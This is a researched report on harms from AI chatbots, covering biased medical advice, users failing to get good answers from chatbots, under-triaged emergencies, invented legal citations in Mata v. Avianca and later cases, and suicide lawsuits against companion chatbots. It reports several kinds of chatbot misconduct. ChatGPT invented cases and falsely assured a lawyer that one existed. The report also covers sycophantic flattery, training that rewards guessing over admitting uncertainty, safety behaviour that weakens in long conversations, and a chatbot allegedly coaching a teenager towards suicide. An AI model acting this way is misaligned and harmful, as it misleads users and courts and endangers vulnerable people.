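Unnecessary care can harm patients, as can a lack of care. An unnecessary psychiatric referral takes up the patient's time and may lead staff to put a physical symptom down to anxiety, while a patient who is refused a scan may go home with an undetected bleed. Some of the patient descriptions could also be medically relevant. A doctor might reasonably keep a homeless patient in hospital longer because he has nowhere to recover. It is much harder to justify a psychiatric assessment for a lesbian with a broken wrist when a straight woman with the same fracture doesn't need one.

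Only the description changed, so it must have caused the differences, but the results do not show where the models learned to react to it. The scans look like propagation if the training text describes a health system in which richer patients get more tests. The referrals could come from pretraining text that often discusses LGBTQIA+ people's health in terms of depression, or from post-training that rewards concern for minorities.

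### Gaps that reversed or disappeared

Two of the same researchers helped run a follow-up on dizziness, *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026). The team gave 12 models 100 invented emergency cases, each in a neutral version and 33 versions with a social description. They asked five yes-or-no questions about each version and repeated everything ten times, for 2,040,000 answers. The descriptions still affected the answers, but this time the models referred homeless patients for mental-health care 7.7 percentage points less often than patients with no description. For Black transgender women the drop was 12.2 points. The models recommended brain scans 4.0 points more often for low-income patients, whereas in Omar's earlier study they had recommended fewer for this group.

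The complaint and the models both differed from those in the first study, so the 2026 result doesn't prove that newer models have reversed the old bias. But it does make it hard to describe a single bias of language models in medicine, since a hospital that corrected for the bias found in 2025 could worsen the one found in 2026.

Pain is a good test of whether models copy doctors' biases, because doctors' unequal treatment of pain is well documented. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite a finding that in one group of emergency patients with similar pain scores, 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid. They also cite an experiment in which half of the white medical students and trainee doctors believed falsehoods about how Black and white bodies differ, and those who did rated a Black patient's pain lower.

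Young and Matthews had 17 models, in 24 configurations, rate pain and choose treatment for patients of four races and both sexes. Some prompts stated race and sex, while others gave only a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons with a white man remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On 50 cases written by a clinician, 237 of 238 differences in pain rating were shown to be smaller than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. The few differences that remained significant under a looser correction, within a single model, favoured Black patients.

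The result for opioids is weaker. The smaller of Young and Matthews's two experiments, which used four models and six cases, could not rule out gaps of about 20 points, so it could have missed one as large as the 11-point gap between men and women in human care. A language model had drafted the six cases, and no clinician had reviewed them. But the choice of model made a large difference. The same white man received the high opioid dose in 6% of answers under one configuration and 93% under another.

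Earlier research found significant differences between groups when GPT-2 and GPT-3 answered questions from the same collection of clinician-written cases. Those two models had no modern post-training, so training on text alone can evidently lead a model to treat patients' pain unequally. The newer models treat the groups evenly, which is consistent with post-training having removed the bias from their answers, but much else about the models also changed.

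Other recent tests also find little effect of race. ChatGPT Health's advice on how urgently to seek care did not change significantly with the patient's race or gender, according to epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026). The triage part of Vohra and Ravikiran's audit of five models found no clear gap either. Another audit, described by Young and Matthews, compared the models' priorities with what later happened to the patients. A history of psychiatric illness, homelessness or drug use led to harmful changes in priority, but race, language and insurance did not. Perhaps developers have trained models to be careful about race but focused less on homelessness.

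Evidence from China is less reassuring. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of three Chinese models, found differences by sex, ethnicity, income and insurance. Answers from Alibaba's Qwen, for example, suggested that women needed less pain medication.

Some audits exaggerate bias by counting every changed answer. In an earlier study of emergency triage by Young and Matthews, swapping the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of answers, depending on the model. But models also change their answers when nothing in the prompt changes. Young and Matthews cite an experiment on clinical decisions in which six models did this at rates of 2.5% to 23.7%. Only changes beyond a model's own rate can be due to gender. Other audits may miss bias by counting only final answers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that a model can recommend the same treatment for two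 patients but add an assumption that one of them won't take his pills.

### Good answers that people could not get

The clearest evidence on misused answers is a randomised trial from Oxford. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 people in the UK. Each read a description of someone's symptoms, then had to name the conditions that might be causing them and decide whether and how to seek care. Some used one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group did not.

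*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) reports that models identified the right condition in 94.9% of scenarios when researchers gave them the scenarios directly, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. Bean and colleagues conclude that people were better off with an online search or their own judgement than with the models.

The researchers read 30 of the conversations to find out why. According to Nature Asia (2026), participants often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes produced misleading or incorrect answers.

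Much of this comes from ordinary ignorance of medicine rather than misunderstanding of AI. A man who asks about a bad headache may not mention that it came on within seconds, because he doesn't know that the speed matters. He would leave the same thing out when talking to a doctor, but the doctor would ask. Taking a history is much of what doctors do. *LLMs for Medical Consultation* cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the referral letter and the history were enough to reach the final diagnosis in 66.

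He may instead have assumed that the program would ask for anything it needed. If it wasn't going to, a false belief about the technology caused the omission. The transcript would look the same in both cases, because it records what he typed but not why. To tell the cases apart, researchers would have to ask participants beforehand how they thought the program worked, then check whether those with mistaken ideas left out more information.

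In a third case, the model itself gives a misleading answer. The fault lies first with the model, though overreliance can add to the problem. People can also trust the model too little and dismiss a correct answer.

Evidence on how far people trust medical chatbots is limited and mixed. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated models' answers to patients' questions. The physicians clearly rated some models above others, while the laypeople liked them all about equally. Laypeople also tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians thought them more accurate and complete. If ordinary users can't tell better advice from worse, they have no good way to decide how much to rely on it, but ten young and mostly European raters are too few to establish whether they can. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for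 health purposes*, a review of published studies, found experiments in which people intended to follow a chatbot's advice less than a physician's. Most of that research measured what people said they would do, not what they did.

The trial has limits. Participants were acting out a written scenario, so they could not feel the symptoms and had less reason to persist than someone who was really ill. The three models date from 2024, and a newer model might get more information from the same users, particularly if its makers have trained it to ask questions.

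### When the program asks the questions

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested that in a much larger experiment. It randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users with symptoms of their own to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Google's Gemini. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four asked the user for more information before settling on a diagnosis, and some worked through the questions that medical students learn to ask.

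The researchers counted the chatbot's answer as accurate if its list of five possible diagnoses included the one a clinician had given the participant. Accuracy was 27.57% higher on average in the four versions that asked for more information than in the user-led version, and each of the four was also more accurate when compared separately. Whether the program followed a doctor's list of questions or chose its own made no significant difference.

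This is strong evidence that the interface causes part of the problem. Because people were assigned at random, all five groups had, on average, the same medical knowledge and the same ideas about AI. The developers changed only the program's instructions, and it became more accurate without anyone correcting the users' beliefs or changing the training data.

The study does not show that false beliefs are harmless. It measured the chatbot's list, whereas Bean and colleagues measured what the person concluded. A user can still misread a good list. Only 1,228 participants reported a clinician's diagnosis, and the researchers work for Google, whose product they were testing. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Rittner and Wulczyn, 2026), a smaller study, suggests that real patients will tolerate such interviews. In it, 100 patients typed their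 history into a chatbot before an urgent care appointment, and the people supervising the conversations never had to stop one. The study had no comparison group, so it provides little evidence on whether the patients were better off.

### Emergencies that a chatbot played down

A model can also give dangerous advice to a user who has described everything correctly. In the February 2026 test of ChatGPT Health, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 60 cases and presented each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race, their insurance and whether a friend made light of the symptoms. Physicians had decided in advance how urgent each case was. ChatGPT Health handled strokes and severe allergic reactions well, but in more than half of its responses to emergencies, its advice was not urgent enough. Mount Sinai describes an asthma case in which ChatGPT Health mentioned early signs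 of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting.

That headline figure is shakier than it sounds. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, point out that it rests on four written cases, each in 16 versions, with 33 failures in 64 responses. The test also made the program choose a letter from A to D and forbade it to ask questions. They put the standard version of the same four cases to six newer models (they could not test ChatGPT Health itself) and varied the format:

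| Format | Emergencies rated as less than an emergency |
|---|---|
| Original wording, answer as a letter | 17% |
| Patient's own style, answer as a letter | 21% |
| Patient's own style, answer in prose | 50% |

Every one of the prose answers in the last row told the patient to get care the same day. The graders had to put this under "within 24 to 48 hours" because the only more urgent grade was going to the emergency department immediately. Waiting until later that day could still be fatal for someone struggling to breathe, but 52% is not a sound estimate of the share of emergencies that chatbots miss.

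These failures don't come from prejudice, and the test had no users to misunderstand the answers. The advice injures people when they believe it, so misplaced trust is part of the harm. But persuading users to be more sceptical would be a poor substitute for making the program tell people with failing lungs to go to hospital.

### Why the numbers cannot be subtracted

The trial's 60-point drop seems to dwarf a 12-point difference in referrals. The two figures measure different things, however:

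| | Omar and colleagues | Bean and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The patient's social description | Whether a person has to get the answer out of the model |
| What the researchers count | Recommended tests, treatment and referrals | Conditions correctly identified |
| Who could be affected | Patients in the disfavoured groups | Anyone who uses a chatbot this way |
| What is missing | How often clinicians would follow the advice | What the participants would have done if really ill |

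The harm that chatbots did is the difference in scores between people with a chatbot and people without one. This is smaller than the drop from 94.9% to under 34.5%, because the control group didn't score anywhere near 94.9% by searching the web. The drop shows how much of the models' ability the users failed to benefit from.

An invented example shows how much the comparison between unequal treatment and misused answers depends on the baseline and the size of the disfavoured group. Suppose 10,000 people consult a chatbot and all follow its advice, and 500 of them belong to a group for which it wrongly advises against a scan 10 percentage points more often. Then 50 people miss a scan because of discrimination. Misused answers affect about 6,000 people if we count everyone who didn't get a correct diagnosis that the model could have given. If we compare the chatbot with a search engine instead,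 and the 10,000 users would have done only 3 percentage points better with the search engine, the chatbot left 300 of them worse off. Discrimination also affects 300 people if the disfavoured group is everyone on a low income, say 3,000 people.

Ranking the harms by severity could reverse the order again. Someone who can't name appendicitis may still go to hospital because of the pain, so a wrong diagnosis in the trial need not mean a wrong decision. A missed scan is more likely to kill a patient than a needless mental-health assessment. No patient was injured in either study, because the advice from Omar's models didn't affect the outcome of any case and Bean's participants weren't ill.

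The failure of communication probably affects more people than unequal treatment does, since it affected users in general and the racial gaps in recent models are small or absent. This judgement applies to 2026, when many people consult chatbots directly. Unequal treatment could well affect more people in a hospital where software drafts the triage decision and patients don't type anything themselves.

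### How each harm could make the other worse

Tessler and colleagues found that social descriptions had the largest effects in ambiguous cases, and that the gaps shrank when the case contained clearer diagnostic information. Bean's transcripts show that members of the public often leave such information out. Together, these results suggest that models are most likely to rely on stereotypes when responding to the kind of message patients write themselves. Researchers who test models on complete cases, as Young and Matthews did, may therefore find less bias than patients would encounter. This is an inference from separate experiments, since Tessler's ambiguous cases were written as clinical vignettes and not by patients.

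A chatbot that relies on the user to volunteer the right details could also discriminate without any prejudice in its training data. It would most disadvantage people who write less fluently, are using a second language or have seldom talked to doctors. This would resemble what the law calls disparate impact. Researchers could measure it with Breda's design by comparing fluent and less fluent writers in the version where the user leads and in the versions where the program asks the questions. If the gap narrowed when the program asked, the interface would have been responsible for part of it.

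Prompts can also include other people's opinions. When the patient's family or friends played down the symptoms, ChatGPT Health's advice in borderline cases changed significantly, mostly towards less urgent care. The odds ratio was 11.7 (95% interval 3.7 to 36.6), so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The same test found no significant effect of race. But if families or colleagues take some patients' pain less seriously, as the white trainees with false beliefs did, those patients will more often type things like "my husband says it's nothing". A program that ignores race will then still send them to hospital less often.

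## Court filings that cite invented cases

In March 2023 a New York lawyer wrote a brief that relied on nonexistent court decisions. He had got them from ChatGPT, which he thought was a kind of search engine. Prejudice in the training data played no part, so the case is the clearest example of harm from a false belief about the technology, although that belief explains only some of what went wrong.

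### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit because Mata had missed the deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted decisions holding that an airline's bankruptcy pauses that deadline. The firm's research subscription covered few federal cases, so Schwartz tried ChatGPT, which he had never used before.

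Judge P. Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) describes Schwartz's exchange with ChatGPT. Schwartz first told it to argue that bankruptcy paused the deadline, then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and "more cases". ChatGPT supplied case names, citations and excerpts, which Schwartz put in the brief. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief because Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court. LoDuca checked the style but read none of the cases.

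Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers wrote that they could not find most of the cited cases. In April Castel ordered LoDuca to produce copies, and the two lawyers sent him excerpts that ChatGPT had written. Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, was real. It replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two commercial legal databases. Schwartz first presented this answer as having misled him, but later said he had asked only in May, when he already suspected the cases were fake.

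Schwartz testified that he had thought of ChatGPT as a "super search engine" that could not make up cases. When he could not find *Varghese*, he assumed it was unpublished or hard to get.

Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge whom ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion. He punished the lawyers for bad faith, and did not object to the use of reliable AI tools in legal work. He wrote that the record would look quite different if the lawyers had told the truth when Avianca or the court first questioned the cases. In a separate ruling the same day, he dismissed Mata's claim because it was filed too late.

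### How a model produces a case that does not exist

ChatGPT gave the citation for *Varghese* as 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019). That means page 1339 of volume 925 of the Federal Reporter, third series, which prints the decisions of federal appeals courts such as the Eleventh Circuit. Pretraining data contains an enormous number of citations, so a model learns their form very well. But any particular case may appear only a few times, too few for the model to learn its details.

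When a user asks for supporting cases, the likeliest continuation is a list of cases. The model writes each one a token at a time, choosing a name that suits an airline dispute, then a volume that suits the court, then a page and a year. Each part is plausible given the parts before it, but no step compares the finished citation with a list of real ones. Castel's checks on *Varghese* turned up real pieces in a false combination:

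| Part | What ChatGPT wrote | What Castel found |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Varghese and China Southern Airlines | No party called Varghese in that court's electronic records, which began in 2010 |
| Volume and page | 925 F.3d 1339 | A different case, from another appeals court |
| Docket number | 18-13694 | An unrelated case against the US Attorney General |
| Judges | Jordan, Rosenbaum and Higginbotham | All real, but Higginbotham belonged to another court |

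Another citation was partly correct. *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* is a real Supreme Court decision, printed at 516 U.S. 217. ChatGPT kept the name and the number 516 but attributed the case to a different court and a different series of case reports. It also described the case as discussing bankruptcy, which the real decision does not. *Ashcroft v. Iqbal*, which American judges cite constantly, was one of the few authorities in the brief that were both real and relevant. That fits the explanation, because a model can reproduce a citation that appears thousands of times in its training data.

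Small uncertainties about each part of a citation add up. If a model gets each of five parts of a little-known citation right 90% of the time, independently, it will get all five right only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The other 41% of its citations will contain at least one error but look just as plausible.

The model could have replied that it knew of no such case, but training may discourage that. OpenAI researchers argued in 2025 that training and testing reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, according to the news digest *Anthropic copyright suit settled for $1.5 billion*. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so guessing pays even when *p* is tiny. If a wrong answer costs *c* points, the average becomes:

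p − c(1 − p)

The expected score for answering is above zero only when *p*, the chance of being right, is greater than c / (1 + c), where c is the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of three points, a model would score better by answering only when it was more than 75% sure.

Schwartz's prompts made matters worse because they asked only for cases on his side. Avianca pointed out that his brief cited no existing authority holding that bankruptcy pauses the deadline. If no such authority existed, ChatGPT could only have given him what he asked for by inventing it. Asking ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real could not help, because it generated that answer the same way it had generated the case.

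### What search tools have changed

Many chatbots and legal research products now search a database first and place the results in the model's prompt, so the model has a real citation to copy. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, helps but doesn't prevent all errors. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues in which legal research systems of this kind still hallucinated, or produced false material, at rates of 17% to 33%. If a lawyer relies on ten answers and each has a 17% chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is about 84%.

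Those products are older than today's. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, explains that by November 2026 users could connect several popular AI assistants to CourtListener, a free archive of court records. Hicks, who works for the archive's publisher, describes the remaining mistakes as subtler. A model may cite a real case for a point the case does not make, or rely on a decision that a higher court has set aside. In tests of AI-written briefs, even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client didn't need to give up. Only a careful reader will catch these errors, whereas a citation lookup catches an invented case in seconds.

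Search engines have also started to write answers. In autumn 2026 a senior British prosecutor cited an imaginary case to the High Court. According to a report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026), the Guardian understood that the case came from an AI response during an internet search. Schwartz mistook a text generator for a search engine, which is easier to do when one web page shows both search results and generated answers.

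### More than 2,300 cases

Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, has kept a public database of court cases involving AI hallucinations since 2025. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that it held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. Charlotin finds them through tips, targeted searches and automated extraction. A case generally qualifies only if a court found or implied that someone relied on material invented by AI, though Charlotin says in *AI Hallucination Cases* that he also includes some decisions where AI use was only alleged. The database leaves out fakes that nobody noticed, and it covers the United States best because court records are easier to get there.

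Most of the people involved have no lawyer. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, counted 1,492 American entries on 12 October, of which 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers.

The number of cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin credits better models and tools for most of the decline. Some of it is probably due to delays in adding cases to the database. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, but only 117 of its cases date from October or later, so at least 33 of the additions were older decisions. The counts for recent quarters will presumably rise.

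Filings that cite invented cases are a small share of the courts' work, and Charlotin himself thinks there are not that many, "all things considered". Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026) put the American figure at about 955 out of roughly 40 million cases filed since January 2023, or one in 42,000. This rate understates the risk in a contested case, since many lawsuits involve no legal research.

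Penalties have become heavier. The largest that Vaquill found for an American lawyer was $110,204.38, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, though the median was $3,000. These figures include opponents' legal fees as well as fines. ComplexDiscovery reports that the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, imposed $30,000 in penalties in March 2026. Losing the right to practise can cost a lawyer far more. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit suspended a lawyer for six months over a brief with invented material and false statements about his use of AI. *Matter of Mike Singh SETHI, Attorney* (Mullane, 2026) records that the immigration authorities then barred him from their courts for the same period. In November the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer for dishonesty about four invented cases and for other misconduct, including neglect of clients, according to Court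 News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026).

### Ignorance or haste

Lawyers have kept citing invented cases despite the publicity around *Mata*, which suggests that the problem is not simply that they don't know chatbots invent them. In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison hoped the story would "inoculate" the profession, a hope he calls naive in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025). Vaquill's count of American entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

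The count could rise even if each user had become more careful, because far more lawyers now use AI and opponents have learned to look for fakes. The rise therefore does not prove that lawyers knew about the risk and carried on. Pfefferkorn, in *Who’s Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, examined 114 American cases up to October 2025 and writes that in many of them the lawyer had not understood that AI tools could produce false results. Companies encouraged this mistake. Charlotin found that most of the main legal technology vendors had overclaimed about hallucinations and later backtracked, according to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026).

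Pfefferkorn also blames overwork and limited support. In her sample, 90% of the firms were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers. But most American law firms are small, so this is weaker evidence about workload than it appears.

*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware case that ignorance can't explain. The lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The day after opponents told him that his brief contained fabricated quotations, he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases.

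The filing in *Mata* had more than one cause. A false belief about ChatGPT explains why Schwartz wrote the brief, but LoDuca signed it because he trusted a colleague of more than 25 years. The false belief also doesn't explain Schwartz's conduct after he searched for *Varghese* and found nothing. Castel called this conscious avoidance, which means suspecting that something is probably true and taking care not to find out.

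### How far people overestimate a model

Haste and false belief are partly linked, because a busy lawyer decides whether to check partly by guessing how likely an error is. A lawyer can know that models invent cases and still think it happens too rarely to worry about.

Mark Steyvers and colleagues studied such guesses in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025). Participants read a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. They overestimated the models' accuracy when they saw the explanations that the models normally give. Longer explanations raised their confidence further, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, participants' estimates came closer to the models' actual accuracy. Schwartz described a similar effect when he said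 that the fake cases had judges' names, detailed facts and legal analysis that sounded authentic.

Knowing more about AI may not help lawyers avoid citing invented cases. In *AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser* (2025), Daniela Fernandes and colleagues had 246 people use ChatGPT on 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. They scored about three points higher than a comparison population without AI, but overestimated their own scores by about four points. Those who knew more about AI judged their scores less accurately. The study measured people's confidence in their own work with ChatGPT, and people may overrate their work without AI too. Participants also risked nothing by being wrong, whereas a lawyer risks a fine and can check cases in a database. Still, the results suggest that requiring somebody to open every cited case would prevent more of these errors than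 a training course on how models work.

### Who pays for an invented case

Much of the harm from invented citations falls on opponents and courts. Opponents spend hours searching for decisions that don't exist. One New York federal judge ended a case as a sanction for false citations and later ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. Courts lose time as well. By the end of 2025, judges around the world had issued about 712 decisions dealing with the problem, nine-tenths of them that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025).

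Charlotin told AFP in *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) that clients can miss out on good arguments their lawyer never looked for, though some still win because they were right on the merits. People without a lawyer have nobody else to blame or sue. According to Charlotin, a federal court in California in 2024 dismissed the case of a man who had represented himself and cited several invented cases. The dismissal was "with prejudice", so he could not bring the case again.

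An unfair job rejection is usually harder to put right than a brief that cites invented cases. The opposing side has every reason to challenge the brief, the judge can look up its citations, and a higher court can correct the result. In May 2026 a California appeals court reversed a judgment in a case where, according to Charlotin, both a lawyer and the judge had relied on invented law. A rejected applicant normally sees neither the program's score nor the reason for it, and if the recruiter simply follows the program's advice, nobody challenges it. Most of the court cases Charlotin has found therefore seem less severe and easier to reverse than a long run of unfair rejections. The exceptions are serious, because a bad brief can contribute to a deportation, a prison sentence or the loss of a child, and an invented case that nobody spots may never be corrected.

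The two kinds of harm also overlap. Pfefferkorn points out that most Americans can't afford a lawyer, so the people most exposed to a chatbot's legal errors are often those with the least money. Invented sources can carry bias too. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 of the references in 2025 papers were hallucinated. These references disproportionately credited men and already prominent scholars.

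## Deaths linked to companion chatbots

Several families have sued chatbot companies over the deaths of relatives who had confided in a chatbot for weeks or months. People use companion chatbots for friendship, romance or emotional support. Character.AI built its product for this purpose, and many people use ChatGPT, a general assistant, in the same way. The families do not blame prejudice in the training data for the deaths, which are the gravest harm that anyone has attributed to treating a program as a person.

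### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google. She alleged that the company had designed its chatbots to pass for real people, including a therapist and a lover, and that her son had become intensely attached to one of them. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protects what its chatbots write. Google said it had no part in designing or running the app.

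In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that a chatbot's output is speech. According to K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026), she also treated the app as a "product" and allowed claims against a company that had supplied the underlying technology. Treating the app as a product matters because the maker of a defective product can be liable without proof that it was careless. But Conway was deciding only whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim.

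The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, so the case will probably never show whether the chatbot caused the death. Tech Justice Law, which represents Garcia, still listed the case as active on 18 February, perhaps because the lawyers had not finished the paperwork.

Character.AI's parent company filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the platform, at more than $32 million. Disney won a licence to some of the technology, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the larger bid includes $24.7 million in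 cash and covers 21 million user accounts, and that state regulators object to the deal. A court hearing on 7 and 8 December will decide whether the sales go through, according to Faisal's *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (2026).

A bankruptcy filing normally pauses lawsuits against the company, and secured lenders are paid before people with injury claims. Families whose cases are still open may therefore recover little from Character.AI even if they win in court.

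### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August for wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports. They say he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork, and that it became his confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and coached him towards suicide. They also say OpenAI had technology for blocking requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it on conversations about self-harm. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), their products liability claim is that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect.

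OpenAI responded in November 2025 that the death was "not caused by ChatGPT". According to the filing described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), Raine told the chatbot that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, and it directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

The second figure helps OpenAI less than it seems to, because although a safeguard worked many times, the conversation continued after each referral. A teacher who heard the same things would have called his parents. OpenAI (2025) wrote in *Helping people when they need it most*, on the day of the lawsuit, that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy, and that it was still exploring ways to contact someone the user trusts.

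No court has decided who is right, and the litigation could last years. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) grouped *Raine* with 11 other ChatGPT cases in February and paused them all until a judge was assigned to manage them. OpenAI had supported the grouping, which the Raines opposed. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reports that by July there were about two dozen such suits and lawyers expected 50 or more. In August the new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved the lawyers who will lead for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

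The state of Florida also sued in June 2026, and eight more states did in October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the October suits mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not.

### How many users are in distress

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates the share of users who show signs of distress in a given week. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025), so the shares convert as follows:

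| Sign in the user's messages | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap, so they cannot be added together. OpenAI also warns that its software has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases. Because real cases are so rare, false alarms can make up most of the count. If 400,000 users were planning suicide, and the software caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else, it would flag 360,000 people correctly and about 800,000 by mistake, for a total close to OpenAI's 1.2 million. The true number could also be higher than the estimate, because some people hide their plans.

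The figures also do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. In US government surveys, about 5% of adults report having seriously considered suicide in the past year, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are suicidal.

How often such people receive a dangerous reply matters more for harm, but OpenAI has not published that rate. It estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut undesirable replies about suicide and self-harm by 65% in ordinary use, but does not give the rate before or after. On a set of difficult test conversations, the share of acceptable replies rose from 77% to 91%. OpenAI picked those conversations because models handle them badly, so the remaining 9% can't be used to estimate how many of the 1.2 million get a bad answer. OpenAI's later post, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), reports further gains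 on tests but no new estimate of how many users are in distress.

### How a conversation could become dangerous

**Attribution of mind.** People attribute a mind to a program when they treat it as having feelings, intentions or concern for them. "Stochastic Parrots" warned in 2021 that readers imagine an author behind fluent text, but the habit is much older. In the 1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that turned a user's statements into questions. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet she asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. In a 2024 survey of 300 Americans by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming, two-thirds thought ChatGPT might have some degree of conscious experience, and frequent users were more likely to think so.

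Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them. Post-training can produce it if human raters prefer answers that agree with their own views. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user to a correct one. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users too much, and the company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. OpenAI describes someone who has not slept for two nights and feels invincible enough to drive around the clock. A chatbot that explores the idea with interest, instead of telling the person to rest, may reinforce it.

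**Long conversations.** OpenAI also wrote that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation gets longer. ChatGPT might give a crisis line's number when a user first mentions suicide, but give an answer that violates its safeguards many messages later. Long conversations would be riskier even if the safeguards never weakened. If each reply to a sensitive message is safe 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of at least one unsafe reply in 100 is 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

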